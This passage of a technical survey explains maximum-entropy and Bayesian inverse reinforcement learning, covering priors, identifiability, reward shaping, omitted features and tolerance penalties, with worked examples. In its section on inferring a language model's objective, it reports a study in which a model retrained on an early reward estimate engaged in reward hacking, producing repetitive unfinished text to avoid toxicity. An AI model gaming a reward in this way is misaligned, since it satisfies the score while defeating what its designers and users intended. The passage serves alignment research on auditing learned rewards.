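Requiring p = 0.8 exactly leaves a single hypothesis, so the observer is certain of p before applying the likelihood. Multiplying by the likelihood twice, as if the person had chosen A on 32 days out of 40, would be a milder version of the same mistake. The standard deviation would fall from 0.088 to about 0.063, even though the observer had learned nothing new.

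The standard maximum-entropy method avoids this mistake because it uses f̂ only once, as a constraint, but it treats an estimate as a known expected value. A constraint and a likelihood can legitimately be combined when they come from different data. For example, a taxi firm's odometers might give the average trip length over several past years, while an observer has detailed routes for one recent week. If drivers' habits haven't changed, the average could restrict the prior and the routes could supply the likelihood.

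In a 1979 paper that Foley and Scharfenaker quote, the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who introduced the principle of maximum entropy in 1957, distinguished statements about a distribution from statements about a sample. "The person's chance of choosing A is 0.8" is a statement about a distribution. It can serve as a constraint, but Jaynes held that Bayes' rule cannot use it, because it doesn't describe an event. "The person chose A on 16 days out of 20" is a statement about a sample, which Bayes' rule can use but which cannot serve as a constraint. Foley and Scharfenaker reject the claim that Bayes' rule cannot use a statement about a distribution. Their hypotheses are themselves distributions, so such a statement rules some of them out, as any evidence does. Jaynes's claim about samples is the one that matters for demonstrations, because a record of behaviour is always a statement about a sample.

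Jaynes thought the distinction made little practical difference, since the two methods give identical distributions for large samples. But the usual method still needs a rule for turning a sample into a constraint, and the usual rule sets expected values equal to sample averages. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and points out that other rules lead to very different probabilities. For example, a rule could require only that the expected value lie near the sample average.

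Jaynes defended the rule by arguing that matching the averages also maximises the likelihood. The physicist Ariel Caticha defends entropy methods in general, but sides with Uffink here. In *Entropic Inference* (2012), he objects that Jaynes left out the prior on the multiplier. With that prior included, the most probable expected value differs from the sample average by an amount proportional to 1/m, so the rule is safe for thousands of trips but doubtful for twenty choices.

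Caticha's other objection, which holds however much data there is, is that maximum entropy does not determine which averages to use. The observer can average any function of the data. In the twenty-day record, the observer could also count how often the person switched between options. The learner who tried B for four days and then settled on A switched once, while a person with four scattered slips may have switched eight times. A model fitted to both the share of A and the number of switches would make A on day 21 much more probable for the learner than for the other person. According to Caticha, the observer needs independent grounds for thinking that a particular average captures what is relevant, and without them the method gives "no answer at all". In reward inference, the observer makes that judgement when choosing features.

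### How sharply peaked the prior must be

Even with a legitimate constraint, the Bayesian calculation yields a distribution over behaviours. It reduces to the single maximum-entropy answer only if the prior puts nearly all its weight close to that answer. Foley and Scharfenaker describe such a system as near "statistical equilibrium". A gas can meet this condition because it has so many molecules that arrangements close to maximum entropy vastly outnumber the rest.

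There is no such crowd when the choices are one person's. In the earlier example with a third option, C, maximum entropy divides the 0.2 left over from A evenly between B and C. But under Foley and Scharfenaker's prior, an even split is only 1.15 times as probable as giving all 0.2 to B, so that prior doesn't justify ignoring the uneven splits.

The observer could choose a sharper prior. In *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, Porta Mana (2017) studies priors that behave like exp(−L D(p‖q)), where the number L sets how strongly the prior favours behaviour close to q. Foley and Scharfenaker's prior corresponds to L = 1. With L = 100, the even split is about a million times as probable as the extreme one. But a sharper prior also takes more data to shift. Porta Mana shows that the maximum-entropy forecast results only when m, L and m/L are all large, so that the data first restrict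 p to distributions with the observed average and the prior then determines which of these are most probable.

Twenty choices cannot satisfy these conditions. The table gives the probability of A on day 21 for the same record under three treatments.

| Treatment of the twenty-day record | Probability of A on day 21 |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum entropy with an exact constraint | 0.800 |
| Bayesian, L = 1 | 0.764 |
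| Bayesian, L = 50 | 0.586 |

With L = 50, the person would have to keep choosing A 80% of the time for more than a thousand days before the forecast came within 0.01 of 0.8. With two options, the average determines p, so L doesn't need to be large, and the forecast for L = 1 is fairly close. With more options, the observer needs both a sharp prior and a record long enough to outweigh it.

Porta Mana adds that the approximation makes no sense when possible outcomes far outnumber observations. This is true of city driving, where even twenty junctions allow over a million routes, and Ziebart and colleagues had only about 13,000 trips. This Bayesian justification therefore cannot explain why their forecasts succeeded.

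A better assumption for their case is that the observer believes the feature averages and the number of trips together contain everything in the record that helps to predict the next trip. Under mild conditions, a theorem by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois then implies the exponential formula. The only unknowns are the weights. There are 22 for the taxi drivers, and 13,000 trips are plenty to estimate them.

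Porta Mana considers this assumption too strong. If the observer later computes the average of a new feature from the same trips, the forecast cannot change, because under the model every other average is irrelevant. This is a fair objection to a general rule for handling information, but for a demonstrator the assumption amounts to a theory of behaviour. It holds if the person chooses each trajectory independently, with probabilities given by the exponential formula for a reward linear in the chosen features. If a new average improves the forecasts, the observer has learned that this theory is wrong.

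### Conditioning on an average

The exponential formula also follows from Bayes' rule, without assuming a preference for high entropy. Suppose somebody draws m trajectories independently from q and reports only their average features. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, consider the probability that the first draw was a particular trajectory τ, given that average. Under suitable conditions, this probability approaches p_θ(τ) as m grows while the average stays fixed, with θ chosen to match the average.

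Jaynes's teaching example shows the approach to the limit. Someone rolls a fair die several times and reports an average of 4.5. If there were two rolls, they total 9, so neither was a 1 or a 2, and each is equally likely to have been a 3, 4, 5 or 6. For more rolls, one can find the probabilities by counting the sequences with the right total.

| First roll | 2 rolls | 4 rolls | 10 rolls | Maximum entropy |
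| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.347 |

In the proof, replacing q by p_θ multiplies the probability of a sequence of m draws by exp(θ · total features) / Z(θ)^m. This factor is the same for every sequence with the same total, so it cancels when we condition on the total, and q and p_θ give identical conditional probabilities for any θ. Van Campenhout and Cover choose the θ that makes the reported average the expected one. Under p_θ, the total is then unsurprising, and such a total over many draws carries almost no information about any single draw. The distribution of the first draw given the total is therefore close to p_θ.

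Vasicek (1980), in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, proved a companion result for a finite set of outcomes. Given the averages, the frequencies in the whole series converge to the maximum-entropy distribution. Csiszár (1984) extended the limit theorem from averages to general convex constraints.

Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, proves that a block of draws looks like independent draws from p_θ if the block becomes a vanishing fraction of the series. The theorem doesn't extend to the whole record, and this condition matters when the record is short. Given sixteen A's in twenty days and a reference behaviour of fair coin tosses, the probability that the first ten days were all A is 0.043, compared with 0.107 for ten independent choices that each have an 80% chance of A.

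The result also depends on which values the feature can take. Suppose a feature can be 0, π or 5 and the average is exactly π. Then every draw must have been π, however long the series, and the exponential formula never appears. Exact averages of road lengths could likewise reveal which trips a driver took. Van Campenhout and Cover describe a version of the theorem, due to Lanford, that avoids this by conditioning on the average lying in an interval. For example, if a series of fair coin tosses has between 70% and 90% heads, the probability that the first toss was heads approaches 0.7 as the series grows, because proportions near 70% are by far the most likely in that range.

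A more serious limitation for reward inference is that the theorem concerns draws already made. The die in the table is fair by assumption, so each face has probability 1/6 on the next roll, whatever the average was. Likewise, if q is known to be a fair coin, the probability of A is 0.8 for a day picked at random from the twenty and 0.5 for day 21. Porta Mana complains that writers on maximum entropy seldom make clear whether they are answering a question about past draws or about the next one. The observer can learn about day 21 from the record only if they start out unsure of the person's habits.

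The theorem also does not involve preferences. Someone who chooses by tossing a fair coin every morning will choose A on exactly sixteen days in about one twenty-day record out of 216. The formula gives that record a multiplier of 1.386, the same as for a matching record from someone who likes A, even though the coin-tosser's result is due to chance.

### Whether maximum entropy is Bayesian

A Bayesian observer's probability for an event today must equal the average of the probabilities the observer might hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely each answer is. In 1971, Friedman and Shimony argued that maximum entropy breaks this rule.

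Their argument applies to a person who picks among three routes with 1, 2 and 3 turns. An observer who knows only this and maximises entropy gives each route a probability of 1/3. If the observer then learns that the expected number of turns is 1.5 or 2.5, the probability of the two-turn route falls to 0.268. Any expected number except 2 lowers it below 1/3. The original 1/3 can therefore be the average of the later probabilities only if the observer was certain from the start that the expected number was 2.

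Seidenfeld developed the objection in 1986 in *Entropy and Uncertainty*. He showed that maximum entropy gives the same result as Bayesian updating from a uniform prior when each constraint assigns an event a probability of 0 or 1. But the two can differ when the constraints are expected values. For Jaynes's dice problem, no Bayesian model in which the order of the rolls is irrelevant can reproduce the maximum-entropy forecasts. These results are a reason not to treat the principle as another name for Bayesian updating, though they don't settle whether it is a useful approximation.

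One reply is to enlarge the space of possibilities. Skyrms argued in 1985 that maximum-entropy inference is a special case of conditionalization, which means updating by Bayes' rule on an event. If the hypotheses are distributions, "the expected number of turns is 1.5" is an event that the observer can condition on. With Porta Mana's prior and a large L, the result is close to the maximum-entropy answer.

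This reply works, but a weaker form of Friedman and Shimony's certainty remains. With L = 100, the observer starts out about 95% sure that the expected number of turns is between 1.84 and 2.16. In the twenty-day example, the same prior makes the observer about 95% sure that the person chooses A between 40% and 60% of the time. An observer whose prior is sharp enough to give the exact maximum-entropy answer is therefore nearly certain in advance that the demonstrator behaves like q. In this example, behaving like q means having hardly any preference, so the prior is an odd starting point for learning what someone values.

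Caticha's answer to the paradox depends on what the observer knows. If the observer has no reason to think the number of turns is relevant, its unknown expected value adds no information, and the probability should stay at 1/3. Relabelling the routes and averaging some other quantity could lower the probability of a different route, which shows that the choice of quantity adds information. But if the observer has reason to think the number of turns is the relevant quantity, a probability below 1/3 for the middle route is correct, because the observer no longer starts from ignorance. This answer restores consistency, and it also means that a list of features is a substantive prior belief about the demonstrator.

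Caticha and Giffin reversed the relationship in 2006, presenting Bayes' rule as a special case of minimising relative entropy. In the box of coins from the first section, the joint probabilities before the toss are 0.375 for the fair coin landing heads and 0.375 for tails, and 0.225 for the 90% coin landing heads and 0.025 for tails. The toss comes up heads, so the observer imposes the constraint that heads has a probability of 1. The distribution closest to the old one in relative entropy removes both tails entries and keeps the heads entries in proportion, giving 0.625 and 0.375, as Bayes' rule did.

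The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which rule to treat as basic. Caticha and Giffin's derivation concerns data, where the constraint is that an event happened. Seidenfeld accepted constraints of that kind but objected to imposing a sample average as an expected value. On either view, an observer with a record of twenty choices should use it as data, through a likelihood.

### When a multiplier measures a value

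Settling the status of maximum entropy would not make θ a measure of what anyone wants. If physicists fix the average energy of a gas and maximise entropy, each state gets a probability proportional to exp(−λE), where E is its energy and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. This is the same formula as the one for reward weights, with energy as the feature and −λ as its weight, but physicists interpret λ as an inverse temperature rather than as evidence that molecules prefer low energy.

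A multiplier measures a value only if a theory of choice connects the two, and Foley and Scharfenaker give an example in which they add one. They model firms that enter industries with high profit rates and leave those with low ones. They assume that a firm facing a profit rate x enters with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(x − μ)/T)),

where μ is the rate at which the firm is indifferent and T sets how erratic its decisions are. If μ is 10% and T is 2 percentage points, a firm enters an industry earning 14% with a probability of 0.88 and one earning 6% with a probability of 0.12. Here μ and T describe what firms look for and how reliably they act on it, because the assumed formula for entry gives them that meaning.

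The model also constrains the market. Entry pushes profit rates down and exit pushes them up, so competition limits how far the rates associated with entry and exit can differ. Maximising entropy under this constraint produces a multiplier whose inverse, S, is the scale on which competition evens out profits. S comes from a Lagrangian, as θ does, but no firm wants it or acts on it. The model therefore contains one parameter that describes choice and another that describes the environment, and an observer could not distinguish the two from the entropy calculation alone.

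The twenty-day example needs the same kind of added assumption. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature, then A's value exceeds B's by 1.386 times the temperature. The difference is 1.386 at a temperature of 1 and 0.693 at a temperature of 0.5. This theory cannot fit the reluctant smoker at any temperature, because the smoker usually chooses the less valuable option.

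## From behaviour to a posterior over rewards

If a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known temperature, the weights θ are an unknown fact about that person, and an observer can infer them with Bayes' rule. The hypotheses are now values of θ rather than distributions over trajectories. The observer starts with a prior p(θ), uses the maximum-entropy distribution as the likelihood, and obtains a posterior probability for every possible θ.

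### A prior on the weights

For m independent trajectories, the log-likelihood of θ is m(θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ)), as before, plus terms that don't contain θ and cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the result. The posterior is therefore

p(θ | record) ∝ p(θ) exp(m(θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ))).

With a flat prior, the posterior peaks at the maximum-likelihood weights, so exact matching gives the maximum a posteriori estimate. The number of trajectories, m, affects the width of this peak but not its position.

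Near its peak, the log posterior is close to a downward parabola whose curvature is m times the covariance matrix of the features under p_θ. The posterior is therefore roughly normal, and its covariance is the inverse of that product. With a single feature, the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(m × the feature's variance). In the twenty-day example, the feature's variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

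| Record | Peak of θ | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations either side | Same range as share of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 of 20 days | 1.386 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 2.50 | 57% to 92% |
| 1,600 of 2,000 days | 1.386 | 0.056 | 1.27 to 1.50 | 78% to 82% |

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes its use for reward models that score the output of language models, with a Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear final layer. With twenty days of data, the approximation is slightly inaccurate. The exact posterior under a flat prior has a mean of 1.485, a standard deviation of 0.590 and a longer right tail. Under this exact posterior, the probability that the person prefers B (θ is negative) is only 0.2%.

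The width of the posterior describes the observer's uncertainty about a fixed θ. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) instead studies a reward that itself varies at random from one occasion to the next.

A flat prior on θ can favour strong preferences. If it is flat from −10 to 10, the observer starts out 78% sure that the person picks the same option on more than 90% of days. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 favours milder preferences. It moves the peak for the twenty-day record to 1.08, which predicts A on 75% of days, so the predicted and observed averages no longer match exactly (the next section treats such priors as tolerances). If the person chooses A on all twenty days, this prior puts the peak at 2.13, whereas exact matching puts it at infinity.

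### Optimal action values and confidence

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had put a prior on rewards a year before maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning appeared. Their likelihood for taking action a in state s is proportional to

exp(α Q*(s, a)),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking that action and behaving perfectly ever after. The number α expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well, and plays the part of the inverse temperature β. In the twenty-day example, Q* is θ for A and 0 for B, so with α = 1 this likelihood is the same as the maximum-entropy one.

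The two differ in longer tasks because Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator may slip now but plans as if there will be no later slips. Their likelihood has the same form as the action-based model that Ziebart and colleagues used as a competitor. In the earlier example of three routes, two of which share a first road, suppose a driver takes the shared road on half of all trips. Under the optimal-value likelihood, this means that the two first roads lead to equally good routes. Under the maximum-entropy model, a driver with equally good routes would take the shared road on two-thirds of trips, so an even split means that each route on the shared road is worth ln 2, or 0.693, less than the separate one. The right answer depends on whether the driver chooses whole routes or one turn at a time, which can't be determined from first turns alone.

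Ramachandran and Amir's printed formula for the posterior also wrongly treats the likelihood's normalising factor as a constant, although that factor depends on the reward. In the twenty-day example, the formula as printed would make the posterior proportional to p(θ) exp(16αθ), so with a flat prior the largest allowed θ would always be the most probable. Later papers correct this by writing out the factor for each state.

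The model assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. That excludes someone who is still exploring, such as the film viewer who has yet to discover thrillers. The observer can put background knowledge in the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both extremes when a few states are goals and all others have negative rewards. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. One simulated demonstrator hadn't finished learning, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither was Boltzmann-rational, so the result is modest evidence that the method can work even when its likelihood describes the demonstrator somewhat inaccurately.

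### Earlier methods as one search

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that several earlier methods all search for the reward R that maximises p(R) exp(βF), where F scores how well R fits the demonstrations. The methods differ in F and in the prior p(R).

| Method | What F measures | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | The demonstrator's return minus the best achievable return | Uniform |
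| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same shortfall, possibly squared | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | The learned policy's smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared gap between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | The log-probability of the demonstrations | Uniform |

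The scheme makes hidden preferences among rewards explicit. But the last row is the only one in which F is the logarithm of a probability for the data. The other scores have a best-fitting reward, but the width of a posterior built from them depends on an arbitrary choice of β.

Choi and Kim also tested what a prior adds to the maximum-entropy likelihood. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian and generated ten demonstrations of 50 steps on a 24-by-24 grid with 36 features. The average distance between the inferred and true weights was 6.05 with a uniform prior and 0.83 with the true Gaussian prior. Setting every weight to zero would have given about 1.9. Yet the resulting policies lost similar amounts of value, 0.33 with the uniform prior and 0.19 with the Gaussian. Much of the error in the weights was probably in their scale, since very large weights best explain a demonstrator who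 never errs. The Gaussian prior also had an advantage in this test because it was the distribution that generated the weights, which an observer of real people wouldn't know.

Choi and Kim prefer the peak of the posterior to its mean. In their example, five states form a chain with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action tends to move right, towards the large reward, and the other returns to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to move right. The best policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action when it is at the left end, whereas the best policy for the peak copies the demonstrator. This difference is partly due to the prior. Choi and Kim centred it on the true rewards but restricted every reward to between 0 and 1, which moved the prior means of the two end rewards from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54. The prior's peak stayed at the true rewards. However, the peak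 of the posterior still ranked above the mean with a uniform prior, so the example does show that averaging over a broad posterior can produce a policy that differs from the demonstrator's.

### What a point estimate loses

Ramachandran and Amir take the opposite side and support it with a theorem. A fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so averaging that return over the posterior gives the policy's return under the posterior mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest average return over the posterior. This doesn't contradict Choi and Kim, who evaluate a policy under one particular true reward in their example.

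A system that maximises only average return and can't gather more evidence therefore needs only the posterior mean. Exact matching gives the posterior's peak, which can differ from the mean. In the twenty-day example, the peak is 1.386 and the mean is 1.485.

An assistant that can ask a question before acting needs more than the posterior mean to decide whether to ask. Suppose it can provide A tomorrow in place of B, but doing so causes an inconvenience known to equal 1 unit of reward. After twenty days, the expected gain is 0.485, so the assistant should go ahead if it can't ask. But there is a 21% chance that θ is below 1, in which case the person ends up worse off. Averaged over the posterior, this possible loss is 0.059, so a question that would reveal θ is worth asking if the inconvenience of asking is less than 0.059 units of reward. After 2,000 days, the risk is negligible and asking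 has almost no value. Exact matching returns 1.386 in both cases, so an assistant with only that number can't work out when to ask.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the quality of a posterior matters. Sampling from a posterior over rewards is slow, because each candidate reward normally requires solving a planning problem. Their method instead learns a distribution over optimal action values and derives the rewards from it, since the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the best action that follows. They tested it on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. The cautious policy in the table maximises average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior. Returns are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores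 100.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Return, mean reward | Return, cautious policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling from the posterior | 88.8% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | 90.1% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL, an earlier approximation | 52.1% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, and acting on its mean was worse than acting at random. With samples from the true posterior, caution raised the return in the worst 10% of cases only slightly, from 59.9 to 62.1. The policy that was best under the true reward scored −4.1 on that measure, because it crossed states that the demonstrations never covered. The intervals also helped in choosing where to request new demonstrations. The new method gained almost as much from each request as sampling did, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. These results come from simulated demonstrators who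 were Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, as the likelihood assumes, so a 90% interval may not contain the true value 90% of the time when the demonstrator is a person.

### Inferring the objective of a language model

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply AVRIL to language models in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, treating each sentence as a trajectory and each next word fragment as an action. They report better reward models and fine-tuning than standard methods that compare pairs of sentences. The grid results are a reason to check the width of such a posterior before relying on it.

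Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a posterior over rewards to investigate what objective a language model had learned. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the models' output. Each piece of evidence was a pair of completions of the same prompt, the first from the trained model and the second from the original model. They modelled the reward as linear in features taken from the model's internal representation of the text, with a Gaussian prior on the weights and a fixed temperature. The probability of preferring the first completion has the same form as the probability of choosing A over B, with the difference between the completions' features replacing the single feature.

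They updated the posterior over five rounds, adding new pairs each time. With a Llama model of about one billion parameters, the posterior narrowed in each round, and its predictions became more accurate and better calibrated. They then retrained the original model using the posterior mean as the reward. The mean from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a system scores well through behaviour its designers didn't want. The model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, unfinished text. Means from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did.

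This is an example of the danger of optimising a poorly determined estimate. But the first round also had the least data, so the experiment doesn't show that the posterior's width would have been enough warning. Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a completion's reward and its distance from the training data. With a linear reward and a Gaussian posterior, that uncertainty is a kind of squared distance in feature space, so a high correlation is expected almost by definition.

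### Different rewards behind the same choices

More demonstrations narrow the posterior only where they change the relative likelihood of two rewards. If two rewards predict identical behaviour, each demonstration multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them remains the same as in the prior.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how many such rewards there are. They assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy π perfectly, along with the environment, the discount factor γ and the inverse temperature β. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

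r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

produces exactly that policy, and no other rewards do. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers and the policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, which leaves one free number per state. Changing v is known as reward shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economists' models of repeated choice.

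Suppose A is exercise and B is rest, and today's choice affects how the person feels tomorrow. The person exercises on 80% of days, whatever happened the day before, and γ is 0.9. Two explanations fit perfectly:

- The person enjoys exercise, which is worth 1.386 more than rest, and yesterday's choice makes no difference.
- The person dislikes exercise, which is worth 0.414 less than rest, but a day that follows exercise is worth 2 more than a day that follows rest.

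In the second case, exercise is worth −0.414 today and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 tomorrow, for a total of 1.386. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so an observer who starts out thinking the first is three times as likely as the second will still think so after a million days. They would predict different behaviour if exercise stopped affecting the next day. The first person would still exercise 80% of the time, while the second would drop to 40%.

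Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in a second setting can remove the ambiguity. If the observer sees behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, they can determine the reward up to an added constant. In the example, someone with a discount factor of 0.5 would exercise 80% of the time under the first explanation and 64% under the second. The theorem applies only if two demonstrators have the same reward, or one demonstrator moves between settings, and the behaviour fits the model in both settings.

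In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that even the limited guarantee from a single setting depends on the entropy bonus. The set of possible rewards can be larger with a different bonus for randomising, or with safety limits on the demonstrator. They also show that a learned reward carries over to arbitrary new dynamics and constraints only if the observer has recovered it up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, where rewards for situations that never arise are also undetermined.

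Some methods add a rule that selects one reward from the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the rule still selects a reward, but it may not be the demonstrator's. Any policy that gives every action some probability is the best policy for some reward. So if the observer places no limits on the reward, a perfect fit is not evidence that the demonstrator chooses as the model assumes.

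### Scale and temperature

The results above assume β is known. If it isn't, the record determines only the product βθ. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences, makes the same point about rescaling a reward and its noise together.

Suppose the observer considers inverse temperatures β of 0.5, 1 and 2 equally likely and gives θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the person keeps choosing A on 80% of days, the three values of β correspond to weights θ of 2.773, 1.386 and 0.693. The probabilities of the three values of β settle at 5%, 47% and 48%, and further observation does not change them. This split comes entirely from the prior on θ, which makes a weight of 2.773 implausible.

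The uncertainty affects decisions. At β = 2, the assistant should leave the person with B, because A is worth only 0.693 more, which is less than the inconvenience of 1. Changing β doesn't affect the ratios between weights, because it rescales them all equally. If a driver would accept two extra miles to avoid one hard turn, that trade-off is the same at any β. Comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires a temperature for each of them, which a later section covers.

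### Dependent features

A linear reward with few features can hide the shaping problem because it can't represent the rival explanation. If the only feature is the number of days of exercise, no θ can represent "dislikes exercise but likes the day after". Adding a feature for days that follow exercise brings the problem back, because the averages can't separate the two weights. The new feature's discounted total is always 0.9 times that of exercise, plus a constant set by the starting state.

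Such a dependence appears in the posterior as a direction with no curvature. If the earlier observer, who gives A and B separate weights, puts a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each, the estimate of the difference between the weights becomes precise as the record grows, but the estimates of the individual weights don't.

| Standard deviation | 20 days | 2,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
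| Difference between the weights | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| Weight on A, correct posterior | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Weight on A, approximation that ignores correlations | 0.47 | 0.056 |

The last row shows the result when an observer approximates the posterior by independent normal distributions, one per weight. This takes much less computation, but the weight on A then appears to become precise even though the data never determine it. Bou and colleagues used an approximation of this kind and took its shrinking volume as evidence that the reward was becoming identifiable. Features from a language model are often correlated, so the shrinkage may overstate how precisely the data determined the reward.

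### A value that nobody measured

A feature missing from the list can distort the weights of the features on it. Suppose a driver chooses among ten routes. Five use the motorway, and one of them is scenic. The other five use local roads, and four of them are scenic. The driver gives scenery a weight of 2 and doesn't care about motorways. The observer records only whether each trip used the motorway.

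A scenic route is e² = 7.389 times as probable as a plain one. The relative probabilities therefore sum to 4 + 7.389 = 11.389 for the motorway routes and 1 + 4 × 7.389 = 30.556 for the local routes, so the driver uses the motorway on 27% of trips. The observer matches this frequency by giving motorways a reward weight of ln(11.389/30.556) = −0.987 and concludes that the driver dislikes them.

More trips make the observer more confident in this mistake. After 20 trips with this average, the standard deviation of the weight would be 0.50, so the true value of 0 would be about two standard deviations away. After 2,000 trips, the standard deviation would be 0.05 and the true value would be about twenty standard deviations away. If scenery were equally common on both kinds of road, the two sums would be equal and the inferred weight would correctly be 0.

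The model predicts this driver perfectly in the original city, but its forecasts fail where scenery is distributed differently.

| Scenic routes | Actual motorway share | Predicted motorway share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 motorway, 4 of 5 local | 27% | 27% |
| Equally common on both | 50% | 27% |
| 4 of 5 motorway, 1 of 5 local | 73% | 27% |

Leaving out a person's circumstances distorts the inferred reward just as leaving out their tastes does. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the observer left out. A driver whose licence doesn't cover motorways would seem to dislike them. In the twenty-day example, if a friend joins the person only on days when the person chooses A, 1.386 is the combined value of A and the friend's company.

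An observer who recorded whether each route was scenic could detect the error, because the fitted model predicts a scenic route on 64% of trips, but the driver takes one on 88%.

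## What a tolerance changes

Exact matching treats the average of a short record as the person's long-run average, and it produces an infinite weight when the record is perfect. The normal prior in the previous section eased both problems by favouring milder preferences. An observer can make the same kind of correction by requiring the model's averages only to be within a tolerance of the observed ones.

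### From tolerances to penalties

The relaxed problem is to

minimise D(p‖q) subject to |E_p[fᵢ] − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) developed a general theory of such problems in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*. They wanted to map where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer, and exact matching overfitted the sample.

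Each tolerance amounts to two limits. The model's average may not rise above f̂ᵢ + εᵢ or fall below f̂ᵢ − εᵢ. Give the upper limit a price aᵢ and the lower limit a price bᵢ, neither of which may be negative. The Lagrangian, leaving out the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, is

D(p‖q) + Σ aᵢ(E_p[fᵢ] − f̂ᵢ − εᵢ) + Σ bᵢ(f̂ᵢ − εᵢ − E_p[fᵢ]).

Now write θᵢ for bᵢ − aᵢ. The two sums become −θ · (E_p[f] − f̂) − Σ εᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ). Only the first of these terms depends on p, and it is the same as in the exact problem, so the best p is again the exponential distribution p_θ. The observer then chooses the prices that make the result as large as possible. For a given θᵢ, that means making aᵢ + bᵢ as small as possible, which happens when one of the two prices is zero and the sum is |θᵢ|. The dual problem is therefore to maximise

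θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ) − Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|.

Adding a tolerance leaves the formula exponential but penalizes large weights. At the solution, a feature's predicted average is exactly εᵢ below the observed average if its weight is positive, and exactly εᵢ above if its weight is negative. If the weight is zero, the predicted average can be anywhere within εᵢ of the observed one. The observer therefore drops a feature if the rest of the model already predicts its average within the tolerance.

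In the twenty-day example, the model predicts A with probability 0.8 − ε, and

θ = ln[(0.8 − ε)/(0.2 + ε)].

This holds until ε reaches 0.3. Beyond that, an even split between A and B is within ε of the record, so θ is 0.

An observer who imposes only one of the two limits gets a weight whose sign is fixed in advance. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this to learn unwritten rules, such as leaving extra space behind a truck, from agents that obey them. Their weights can only be costs. (The inequality printed in the paper points the opposite way from its update rule, and only the update rule produces costs.)

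Instead of setting a hard limit, the observer can charge for the squared gap and minimise

D(p‖q) + Σ (f̂ᵢ − E_p[fᵢ])² / (2α).

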